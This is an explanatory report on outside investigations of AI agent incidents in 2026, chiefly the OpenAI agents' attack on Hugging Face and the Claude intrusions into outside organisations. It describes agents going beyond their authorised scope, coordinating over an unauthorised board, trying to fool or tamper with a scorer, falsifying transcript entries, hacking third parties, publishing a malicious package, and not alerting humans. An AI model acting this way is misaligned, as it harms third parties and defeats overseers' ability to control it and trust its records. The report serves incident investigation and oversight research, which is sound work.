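# Outside investigation of AI agent incidents and the spread of the fixes

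## What an AI agent incident is and what an outside investigator does

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent runs a command, reads the result, decides what to run next, and may go on like this for days. During 2026, agents took unauthorised actions on real computer systems. Most of these agents belonged to laboratories, the companies that train the most advanced models, and in some cases the laboratory let outside researchers examine what its agents had done.

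Several cases that year involved OpenAI's systems. Its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and left thousands of posts on a disused German wiki, and its model GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files. In other cases, Anthropic's Claude models intruded into the systems of outside organisations, and agents took unsanctioned actions during security tests at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Whether all of these count as AI agent incidents depends on definitions that are easiest to learn from a test in which nothing goes wrong.

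### An ordinary test run

Suppose a laboratory wants to know how well a new model can break into computers. Its engineers set up a capture-the-flag exercise, a security test in which the agent must retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, from a target machine. The flag here is the string "heron-4471", which is useful only as proof that the agent got past whatever protected it. The target is a small photo-gallery website with a known flaw in its upload page, and the engineers instruct the agent to get in only through that flaw. The agent works in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the internet and the laboratory's other machines except for a few necessary openings, such as a server from which the agent can install software.

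Before it acts, the model writes out some reasoning, called its chain of thought. Here it writes that the upload page seems to check only the ending of a file's name, so a script disguised as a picture might get through. The model then issues a command (a "tool call"), the sandbox returns the output, and the model reasons again. After forty such rounds it submits "heron-4471". A scorer, the program that decides whether an agent has passed, compares the string with the right answer and records a pass. The transcript is the stored record of the whole run: instructions, reasoning, tool calls and results.

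If the engineers made a mistake and the flaw gives no way in, the agent may report that it failed. It may also look for the flag elsewhere, such as in the scorer's own files or on the internet through the software server. If it finds the flag there, the scorer still records a pass because the string is correct. Investigators begin with the transcript because only it shows how the agent got the flag.

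Outside investigators have to read the chain of thought carefully, since a model's written reasoning may leave out part of what drives its behaviour. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), these models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks and could not complete long chains of serial reasoning without it. Long and difficult misconduct should therefore leave traces in the text, but a single quick choice, such as whether to open a forbidden file, may not.

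### What counts as an incident

An AI agent incident is an event in which an agent did something its developer or user had not authorised and that caused, or could have caused, harm. Other bodies use different definitions. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that sorts press reports about AI by whether harm occurred. It labels its entry on the deleted files, OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an "AI incident" because users and businesses lost data; the page marks this justification as AI-generated. It labels an earlier entry, OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025), a "hazard" because OpenAI had only warned of what its coming models might make possible. A paper for US policymakers, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose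 AI* (2025), also defines incidents by their effects but includes near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not.

Investigators' definition of an incident should include near misses, because luck often determines whether an escaped agent does damage. It should also address authorisation, because if a system causes harm while doing exactly what its owner asked, the useful questions are about the owner.

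The definition above excludes harmless breaches of a rule. If the agent in the invented run opened a folder its instructions forbade it to open, found nothing and carried on, nobody could have come to harm. This would not be an incident, though the laboratory would do well to log it. The German wiki case is harder to classify because it has no obvious victim. The agents left roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had taken about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI has described a gap in reporting rules for behaviour of this kind, which departs from the developer's intentions but produces no security incident and no measurable harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* finds the same gap in the European Union's code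 for AI providers. The wiki case is still an incident under this definition, since agents that can write to one outside website could have written to others with worse results. But "possible harm" can be read broadly or narrowly, and the laboratory, which is usually the first to interpret it, has an interest in a narrow reading.

When a person uses a model to attack somebody, the case is misuse and calls for a different inquiry. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* recounts how, in May 2026, attackers who seemed to be after money probed METR's public systems and used agents heavily to search for weaknesses. Those agents did what their users wanted. One could stretch the definition of an incident to cover the case, since the developer's terms presumably forbade this use, but people decided to attack, and their decision explains what happened. METR (2026), in its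 own post on the attacks, also separates them from cases in which AI agents hack during evaluations.

An earlier theft from METR, in March, is a less clear case. An attacker found an agent that a researcher had left exposed on the internet, prompted it to reveal the key to METR's account with a model provider, and used up $600,000 of credits over three weeks. The event fits the definition because the agent revealed a key that its owner would not have allowed it to reveal. But the main fault was an authentication check that had silently switched off, and an investigator would learn little by asking why the model complied.

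Suppose, finally, that the engineers forgot to seal the sandbox and that the photo gallery's address belongs to a real business. The agent follows its instructions and breaks in. This is an incident because the engineers authorised an attack on a test target and nobody authorised one on the business. The misconfiguration is one of its causes. What the agent believed doesn't affect whether the event counts as an incident, but it matters a great deal when explaining the event, and the Claude intrusions raise this problem.

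METR grades incidents on two scales. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond the user's intended scope, for example by breaking out of a sandbox or acquiring resources it was not supposed to have. Deceptiveness covers the steps it took to avoid detection, such as lying to users or erasing evidence. An agent that mistook a real business for part of an exercise would score low on both, even if it did the business serious harm. Its overreach score would be higher if its chain of thought showed that it recognised the company was real and continued anyway. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents, drawn from public reports, private reports by the companies, and cheating in METR's own tests. This count does not measure how often agents misbehave, because it depends on what the companies chose to share and what METR happened to catch.

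### How an investigation differs from other outside work

Outside experts have tested models for AI labs for some years, mostly before release. In a pre-release evaluation, the evaluator designs situations and tests what the model can do or tends to do in them. Sometimes outsiders review a lab's methods instead. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how the company trained a version of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, to be as dangerous as possible. OpenAI asked third parties to criticise the procedure because repeating it would have cost too much. An incident investigator has to reconstruct a situation that has already occurred, often by accident, rather than design one.

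A compliance auditor compares an organisation's conduct with a written standard. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes processes for identifying systemic risks, including the risk that a model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident. An auditor could check whether OpenAI follows those processes. Even if it follows them all, an agent might still break out of its sandbox by a route that nobody considered when writing the standard.

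Ordinary security forensics is the closest existing practice to investigating an AI agent incident. After the theft in March, METR established how the attacker got in, what the attacker took and how long the theft lasted, and then changed its systems accordingly. The attacker's psychology hardly mattered. When the intruder is an agent, a forensic team still has to find out what was breached, but someone also has to find out why the model acted as it did. Unlike with a human intruder, the laboratory can put the model back in the same situation, with the evidence slightly changed, and see whether it does the same thing again. The laboratory also has the model's training data. Knowing why the model acted matters for the repair, because patching one vulnerability doesn't remove a learned habit of looking for vulnerabilities.

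In the Hugging Face case, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, set out to explain the agents' conduct. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the security compromise, which is a matter for forensics, and the effectiveness of safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry, which are closer to audit.

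### METR's questions of July 2026

METR published a proposal for such investigations on July 28, 2026, one day before it reached that agreement with OpenAI. METR wants laboratories to log incidents systematically and examine the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* divides an investigation's questions into those about the scope and character of the misbehaviour and those about its root cause, meaning the feature of training, instructions or environment without which it would not have occurred.

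METR lists the access that a thorough investigation needs as a single package. The items match the questions roughly as follows, though this pairing is an inference from what each kind of access can show.

| Question | Access it chiefly calls for |
|---|---|
| *Scope and character* | |
| Which models took part, under what conditions, and with which safeguards active? | Complete transcripts or test environments; interviews with staff |
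| How did the agent's reasoning evolve, did it actively deceive people, and did several instances collude? | Complete transcripts |
| Would the agent have done something more severe in other circumstances? | The ability to run every model involved in similar situations |
| *Root cause* | |
| Did particular training runs reinforce the behaviour, and did it emerge suddenly or unexpectedly? | Automated searches of training data; interviews; for more depth, experiments that remove parts of the data |
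| Would the planned countermeasures reliably address the root cause? | The ability to run the models, together with the findings on training |

In reinforcement learning, a laboratory has a model attempt many tasks, scores the attempts, and adjusts the model to do more of whatever scored well. If some training tasks were broken in the way the photo gallery was, and the scorer passed agents that took the flag from somewhere else, then training rewarded that behaviour. An investigator can look for such cases by writing a description of the behaviour and having a second model search the training data for matches (METR calls this tool a prompt-based classifier). From the number of matches, the investigator can tell how often the model had a chance to learn the behaviour, but not whether it learned it there. To test that, METR suggests ablation tests, in which the laboratory removes the suspect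 data and sees whether the behaviour weakens in the resulting model. This gives much stronger evidence but is much more expensive, because it requires training a model again.

The last question in the table depends on the answer. Closing the opening in the software server may be enough if that opening was the only reason the agent escaped, but it leaves the cause in place if training taught the agent to treat every obstacle as something to get around.

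METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower first inquiries that would give the public the basic facts sooner. The August investigation was of this narrower kind. Six of its seven questions closely matched ones in the July proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. Wijk and colleagues state that it did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or how to address it, the two topics that make up the root-cause group. It also did not cover whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

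### Who does the work

Few organisations could answer questions like these. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, formed the nonprofit METR in 2022 out of the evaluation team of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. Redwood Research studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be untrustworthy. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three August investigators, was on Redwood's staff and worked under contract to METR, whose staff page now lists him. Apollo Research, based in London, tests models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that their developers do not share. The UK AI Security Institute evaluates advanced models for the British government. Irregular, a commercial security firm, tests models' hacking abilities for AI laboratories.

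METR is funded mostly by donations. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a philanthropic initiative, and in August 2026, according to Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR*, METR said it had raised $71 million in six months. The UK AI Security Institute is among its donors, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR takes no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, but it does accept free use of their models. The August investigators used about $400,000 of OpenAI's credits in six days, and the credits stolen in March were also a gift from a developer. These credits don't pay salaries, but an evaluator that uses a laboratory's models to read transcripts depends on that laboratory for a working tool.

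Hiring constrains METR more than money does. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* relays a Business Insider report that Barnes has said METR struggles to hire enough researchers despite its funds. Business Insider put the staff at around 35 and the top advertised salary at $503,000. In an earlier forum post, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, Barnes explained that the safety arguments METR has to assess depend on details of how laboratories train their models, so METR needs people who might otherwise work at a laboratory and must compete for them.

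This makes the investigators seem less independent. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the companies. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and METR has hired from Anthropic. A METR spokesperson answered that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended, but that doesn't address the wider complaint. Companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small and that former laboratory staff are well suited to the job. They are probably right about the suitability of former staff, which is also why METR would find it hard to meet the complaint by recruiting elsewhere.

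## Investigating from records: the Hugging Face attack

METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack almost entirely from the messages the agents sent one another and the transcripts of what each agent reasoned and did. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, so nobody could re-run it in the same situation. The investigators had to use what the agents wrote at the time to infer why they acted as they did, even though some agents had falsified parts of their transcripts.

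### The attack

On July 7, 2026, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a large set of capture-the-flag exercises. Each agent received a target program, a known vulnerability in it, and instructions to reach the flag only through that vulnerability. Most of the agents that later attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and calls its "highly-persistent internal model", or HPIM. The other attackers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes HPIM as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

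OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they all installed software from one internal server, where an agent could leave text for others to read. Late on July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Within about four hours, they had a way to calculate the flag for any ExploitGym task without breaking into the target.

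The agents held back from submitting these flags because the paper describing ExploitGym had led them to believe that the scorer would also check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag by a forbidden route. Hundreds of them spent the next few days looking for ways to fool or tamper with the scorer. Some thought that Hugging Face, which hosts datasets from earlier test runs, might hold clues to how it worked. On July 10 one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that somebody had left exposed on the internet. By the afternoon of July 11 the agents were running their own code inside Hugging Face's infrastructure. A large share of them stopped at the same moment early on July 12, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13.

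As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had never set up the transcript check that the agents feared, and any agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had calculated. The transcripts could not have shown this, because they contain only what the agents believed about the scorer. An investigator working from records still needs someone to explain how the test was actually set up.

### Three visits, three sets of data

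Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood expected to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. OpenAI set the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13, and could redact the report before publication. Nearly all the transcripts date from July 7 or later, which is why Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as July 7 to 13. Other outsiders worked on the breach itself. OpenAI (2026) named the security company CrowdStrike among the advisers checking its account of what the models had done inside OpenAI's and Hugging Face's networks.

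The seven agreed questions were these:

1. Which models took part, and what were they for?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the nature of ExploitGym contribute to the misbehaviour?

HPIM accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%. As far as the investigators could tell, nobody had trained HPIM to comply with every request or built it to demonstrate dangerous tendencies. GPT-5.6 Sol ran without the filters that normally block hacking, because it was being tested on hacking. The agents had ordinary ExploitGym instructions, which clearly restricted them to one vulnerability.

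For the other five questions, the investigators relied on two sets of data. The first was a copy of the message board, with about 1.2 million entries. Most entries were pieces of files, which the agents had cut into hundreds or thousands of parts to post them. Reassembled, the entries came to about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages, plus some entries the investigators could not classify. The second was a set of about 1,300 transcripts that included the raw chain of thought. Many were millions of tokens long, tokens being the word fragments that models read and write.

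The investigators did not have all of this at the start, and their account of the incident changed as the data grew.

| Visit | Data | What the investigators learned |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80 transcripts, then about 200 more; some 150,000 board entries, then all 1.2 million late on the last day | Too little about how OpenAI had assembled the data to draw confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | The same 285 or so transcripts and the full board | How to date actions and begin tracing messages to agents; that these transcripts held only a minority of the attack |
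| August 15–16 | 1,196 transcripts from a new search, partly overlapping with the old set | Who organised the projects on the board and in what order; that agents had falsified some records |

The investigators' findings depended as much on how OpenAI chose the transcripts as on how many it supplied. OpenAI found the first 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems or of the vulnerabilities that the agents used. Those transcripts could show how the attack proceeded, but not what share of agents joined it, because the search was less likely to find an agent that saw the board and declined. For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simpler search, close to one that the investigators had proposed, for every ExploitGym transcript between July 7 and July 13 that contained the board's address. It returned 1,074 transcripts from HPIM and 122 from GPT-5.6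 Sol. Because this search selected agents that had come across the board, whatever they did next, the investigators could now ask how many of them took part in the attack.

The larger set also let the investigators correct mistakes. "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the board, turned out to be an agent's name, not a stage in some joint project as they had thought. The agent that started the board had named itself after its task. A later agent with the same task and a much larger budget took a similar name, inherited its notes and became one of the board's main organisers. This second agent sent roughly a tenth of the work assignments on the board while it was active. With only the 285 transcripts, the investigators had been unsure how sophisticated the coordination was.

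### From messages to agents

The name on a board message was weak evidence by itself of who had written it, because writers chose what name to give and nothing stopped one agent from posting under another's name. At least one agent did so by accident, and on July 13 some agents began adding cryptographic signatures to their messages because of this problem.

The investigators used the transcripts to check whether each name on the board belonged to a single agent. To post a message, an agent had to issue a command containing the message's text, and that command appears in the agent's transcript. The investigators could therefore search the transcripts for the command that posted a message and for the points where other agents read it. This showed them which agent wrote the message, which agents read it, and the reasoning on both sides. After tracing many messages this way, they concluded that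 a name usually did belong to one agent throughout.

They also had to work out when each action happened, because the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times for a whole run. Agents sometimes saw the real time, for example when they checked the computer's clock, and the investigators estimated the times of the actions in between. To test the method, they hid a known time and estimated it from the known times around it. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates fell within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours out. Known times tend to cluster, so the trials are a weak test of the method on stretches with few of them. OpenAI supplied exact times for 20 further actions, and these agreed with the reconstruction to within a few minutes.

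The dates matter for claims about who influenced whom. When hundreds of agents take up an idea in one morning, they may have copied it or come up with it independently, and only the order in which they read and wrote can distinguish the two. For example, one agent created a personal mailbox on the board on July 9, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent, apparently without having seen the first mailbox, created one too, and the practice spread from then on.

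### How many joined, and out of how many

About 1,200 agents used the board between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and by the afternoon of July 11 roughly 60% of the board's traffic was about it. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them joined in. The other 200 or so participants must have reached the board later.

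The figure of 700 comes from a search for agents that attacked Hugging Face's infrastructure or did something that clearly served the attack, such as looking online for exposed credentials. Some of these agents may have helped only briefly before turning to other work. It is therefore safer to say that about 700 agents contributed to the attack than that 700 agents broke into Hugging Face.

The figure of 700 out of 1,200 also cannot be used to estimate how often such agents misbehave. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of them, and the 1,200 were the small minority that found the board, in most cases while looking for a way to cheat. But the count leaves out agents that cheated alone. The server area that held the board also contained some 18.8 million other entries, and a sample of these suggested that over 90% had to do with cheating on security tests.

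The investigators concluded that ExploitGym itself was one reason so many agents looked for a way to cheat. They cite an estimate, which they attribute to the benchmark's creators, that 30 to 40% of its targets cannot be exploited through the specified vulnerability. This was unintentional, since it can be hard to tell in advance whether a flaw is usable. Agents with impossible tasks searched widely for another way to pass, and many had budgets large enough to run for days. Because the tasks involved existing software, the agents often thought of downloading other versions of it, which led them to the shared server and then to the board.

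This explanation fits the order of events in the transcripts, but records alone cannot show that agents with solvable tasks would have behaved better. OpenAI researchers also told the investigators that the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May, before these runs. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI's own inquiry reached a similar view, and the company concluded that the breach was a failure of alignment as much as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI failed to act on several earlier signs of models breaking out of their test environments. The broken tasks probably explain why so many agents sought help that week, but not why they built an unauthorised channel to get it and then attacked a third party. The outside investigation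 did not cover the period in which the models may have learned to do this.

### Reasoning as evidence of motive

The first public explanation of the attack was that the agents were looking for the answers to the test. Fortune (2026) reported on July 29, after Hugging Face had published its own technical account, that the models were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass ExploitGym. Wijk and colleagues, however, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer.

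Hugging Face could see which files the agents opened. But an agent looking for answers and an agent looking for clues about the scorer would open many of the same files, so a victim can hardly distinguish the two motives from its logs. The investigators could distinguish them using the agents' chain of thought. They took 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and had an AI model label the reasons each one gave in its reasoning, with as many labels per agent as applied. The reasons included learning about the scorer or gaining access to it for 97 agents, finding a solution or records of other agents' runs for 89, a general interest in obtaining infrastructure or credentials for 66, and helping other agents for 21. When the model had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30.

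On their own, these labels are weak evidence for the conclusion. The investigators had no time to check them in detail, and they say the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want records of other runs to learn how those runs had been scored. The conclusion is credible because of the situation the agents were in. They could already calculate the flag for any task, and many were sure that their own task had no legitimate solution, so a stolen answer would have been of little use to them. Their remaining problem, as they saw it, was the scorer. One of the board's main organisers also seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face once its helpers had found no connection to the test's own machinery, although its transcript ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of budget.

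The reasoning is better evidence for the purpose of the whole campaign than for any single agent's decision to join. The effort to beat the scorer lasted days and left traces everywhere, but agents often decided to join the attack quickly, and such decisions may leave no trace in the chain of thought. Many agents took a task from the board with little deliberation, and agents often had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help them, beyond a hope of finding something interesting. The wish to help fellow agents may also go unrecorded. The investigators found that many agents risked failing their own tasks to run an experiment for the group, and they count a general inclination to help "peers" among the reasons for joining the attack, yet only a fifth of the agents in the sample gave that reason.

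The agents' reasoning is clearer on whether they knew they were exceeding their instructions. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. Another acknowledged that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators checked samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found no agent that thought the hacking was an intended part of the task. Scruples occasionally affected what the agents did. One agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out. Another asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset from a hacked account, but a third agent, which had found the stolen credentials, vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access).

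None of them told a human. A model searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that briefly considered raising the alarm, but none that tried. As far as the model could tell, they held back because reporting was not their task and they saw no easy way to do it. They did not look for a way to report. Most of this conduct would presumably rank high on METR's scale of overreach.

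### How complete were the transcripts?

An investigator who works from records has to ask what is missing from them. In this case, it was possible to estimate what was missing from the transcripts by comparing them with the board, whose contents came from a different system. A message that appears on the board but in no transcript shows a gap in the transcripts.

During the second visit, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board, excluding files, and had an AI model look for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the model found the writers of three. OpenAI searched in more detail and found the writers of six. It then tried about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and could trace 25% of them. Allowing for writers the search had missed, OpenAI estimated that the records covered roughly 30% of what the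 attackers did. The investigators had based their description of the attack on those incomplete records until mid-August.

They repeated the test on the third visit with the larger set. Of 100 new messages, the model traced 93 to the exact command that wrote them. For another six, it identified the agent, or a script the agent had left running, but could not find the command, usually because that part of the transcript was missing. It could not trace the remaining message at all.

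These results suggest that the transcripts record the writing of about 93% of the messages. Because the sample was only 100 messages, the exact binomial 95% confidence interval runs from 86% to 97%. About 99% of the messages were written by an agent that is somewhere in the dataset, with an interval from just under 95% to almost 100%. Wijk and colleagues claim "a bit over 90%" for the recorded activity, which is well within its interval. They claim "well over 95%" for the agents, which is a little more than the sample can establish alone. "Probably over 95%" would be safer, because even if the true share were exactly 95%, a sample of 100 would produce a result at least this high about one time in 27.

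The published figures contain a small error. The table that reports the trace lists seven messages with a known agent but no known command, while the text has six, so the table's rows add up to 101. If 92 messages were fully traced instead of 93, the interval would run from about 85% to 96%, and nothing important would change.

The intervals account only for sampling error and assume that the model traced each message correctly. Its instructions were to search exhaustively and, if that failed, to try again with creative methods. This should reduce the number of messages it missed but could also encourage it to accept doubtful matches. When the agents' computing environments crashed and reset, the transcripts lost recent activity. The investigators used the times of these resets to estimate separately that they had erased 3 to 4% of the agents' activity. This agrees with the result of the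 trace and gives some reason to trust it.

The test also covers only messages on the main board. The agents had other channels elsewhere on the same server, on an outside service, and in datasets on Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication on its server. The investigators thought this estimate was consistent with what they had seen but did not check it carefully.

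### What is missing may not be typical

Some of the missing tenth was probably not lost at random. The resets came in waves, and there is weak evidence that the agents' own tampering set some of them off. Some agents deliberately tried to cause resets because a reset would remove recent entries from their transcripts. The investigators saw no sign that any of them succeeded, but they note that a successful attempt would have erased its own traces. The moments most likely to be missing therefore include some that an investigator would most want to see. Random losses would hardly matter, because the findings rest on patterns repeated across hundreds of agents.

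An unknown share of the transcripts also stop too early, so they leave out the important last step of a run, when an agent submits its answer. The investigators did not carefully examine which forms of cheating the agents finally used. Most of the leading agents stopped abruptly on July 12 anyway, probably without submitting anything.

Agents could have altered the board before OpenAI copied it on July 20. According to OpenAI's account, by July 19 they had gained administrator rights over the machines that hosted it, which would have let them delete or rewrite messages. The investigators found agents that had tried to delete messages before then, but none that had succeeded, and they could think of little reason for agents to tamper with the board. They could not check whether any had, because they had no transcripts from after July 13.

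### Records that the agents falsified

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contain entries that an agent deliberately falsified. The investigators discovered this only on their third visit, after an earlier search for deception had missed it.

The number is a lower bound because the search behind it is known to have missed real cases, including one by the agent that founded the board. At least 20% of the agents clearly expressed interest in tampering, many more than managed it, and earlier searches with looser criteria gave figures of around 50%.

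All the falsified entries that the investigators found were small tests, easy to recognise once somebody looked. In one, an agent ran a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". Nobody found an agent that had used false entries to hide a serious action. A perfect forgery would leave nothing to find, but Wijk and colleagues argue that the gap between crude tests and perfect forgeries is wide, and that agents who had crossed it should have left some attempts of middling quality along the way. They saw none. They also saw no messages on the agents' shared board announcing such a success, though they did not search thoroughly for them. The argument is good for agents that developed their methods in public on a shared board, as these did, but it would be much weaker for a single agent working alone.

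It also helps that the agents did not tamper with their reasoning. A search found no evidence that any of them planned to manipulate their own chain of thought. In the examples that the investigators published, an agent falsifies an entry and then comments in its reasoning on how well the test went, which reveals the falsification. It is unclear why the agents falsified records of their actions but not their reasoning. OpenAI tries not to train its models on the content of their reasoning, and the investigators suggest that this may have taught the models that nobody scores it. If so, the most useful evidence in the inquiry depended on a training choice that a laboratory could reverse.

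In the cases that the investigators saw, the agents' reasoning about altering transcripts always concerned the automated scorer, never a human reader. This matters for judging how deceptive the agents were, since they did far more to deceive a program than to deceive a person. It matters less for the reliability of the evidence, because the falsified entries were in the same transcripts that the investigators had to read.

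### An investigation delegated to a participant

The investigators read only a small part of the transcripts themselves. They had agents do most of the reading, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model that about 5% of the attackers had also run on.

The investigators ran twelve searches over the full set of transcripts, each roughly as follows. They described a kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive humans. GPT-5.6 Sol then went through every transcript in sections, picked out the entries that best matched the description, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Another agent read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, returned to the transcripts where necessary, and wrote a summary with the most striking cases. The investigators read the summaries and checked what they could. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more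 than three people could absorb in the time. For two searches, on joint projects and on team structures, the investigators had no time to read and use much of the result.

Wijk and colleagues name three dangers in this. The most obvious is error. One agent left out a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts.

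The next danger is bias in the agents that the investigators used to study the attack. In one episode, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with a description that made it look harmless. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. Another agent, asked to review the episode, suggested that the write-up might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, because other agents on the board had approved the change. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The investigators therefore worry that their report may be too charitable about the agents' motives and make the agents' teamwork look more impressive than it was.

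Finally, GPT-5.6 Sol might have lied. Instances of it had cooperated with other agents in activity they knew was unwanted, and the investigators feared that reading about this collusion could make the model more likely to join in. They noticed no lies, but they are not confident that they would have noticed one.

These dangers do not affect all the findings equally. The number of messages on the board comes from matching patterns of text, and the main stages of the break-in agree with the separate reports from Hugging Face and OpenAI. The number of attackers depends on a model's judgement, but the behaviour it judged is fairly easy to recognise. The breakdown of motives depends on a model's reading of ambiguous reasoning that nobody checked closely. The finding that the agents rarely tried to deceive humans is the most exposed, because it depends on a model having found little deception,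 and that model tended to read other agents charitably and had a possible reason to cover for them. OpenAI researchers told the investigators that their own monitoring for severe deception had so far found nothing notable, but that work was still under way.

The investigators still defend their reliance on AI. They concede that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors and written clearer summaries. But the investigators had only six days on site. If each of the 1,300 transcripts held just one million tokens, and many held more, the total would be nearly a billion words, at three-quarters of a word per token. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 30 years to read them all. Without AI, the investigators could have read a few dozen excerpts closely, but they could not have known how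 typical those excerpts were. They also found that better instructions to the model removed some of the problems.

This is a convincing case for using AI models to read transcripts, but a less convincing one for using this particular model. A model from another company would have had no part in the attack, though it might have shared some of the same tendencies, and OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system process its unredacted transcripts. An easier safeguard would be to plant invented episodes of deception among the transcripts and count how many the model reports. This would measure how often the model fails to report deception, whether through dishonesty or incompetence, at least for the kinds of deception that somebody had thought to invent.

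## Investigating by experiment: the Claude intrusions

Unlike the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic could re-run the models it was investigating, which were the Claude models that had intruded into outside organisations' systems in 2026. It put them back at chosen points in the incidents, changed what they saw, and compared what they did next. The results led it to withdraw the explanation it had published in July. However, Anthropic was investigating itself, and it chose the transcripts, ran the models and designed the AI graders that scored most of the answers.

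### Four exercises that reached the internet

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents, all in capture-the-flag exercises that the security firm Irregular built. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Anthropic set no limits on where the models could look for the flag and ran them without the filters that block hacking in its released products. In each run, one agent worked alone for 10 to 34 hours.

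| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | What the model did outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (January 2026) | It made its target unreachable by mistake, and the command for giving up did not work | Found a password on an outside party's machine, gained administrator access, collected more credentials and read one person's personal information |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It could not get the flag from a fictional company's chat application | Attacked a real company with almost the same name, downloaded user records and, in the most aggressive run, deleted a user's account |
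| Claude Mythos 5 | It settled on a plan that needed the public internet | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside machines installed, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's live database |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Went looking for the target, broke into one outside company's system, and stopped when it recognised that the company was real |

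Anthropic is most concerned about the Mythos 5 case, although the Opus 4.7 runs did more damage. Mythos 5 had read that an employee of the fictional company regularly installed a package that did not yet exist on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most Python software. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and most email providers required a phone number. To buy a number, it tried to use credentials for payment services and looked for cryptocurrency. It then found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. PyPI removed the package within an hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 machines that installed it belonged to security vendors that install new packages to inspect them, but the model could not control who installed it.

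### Two searches

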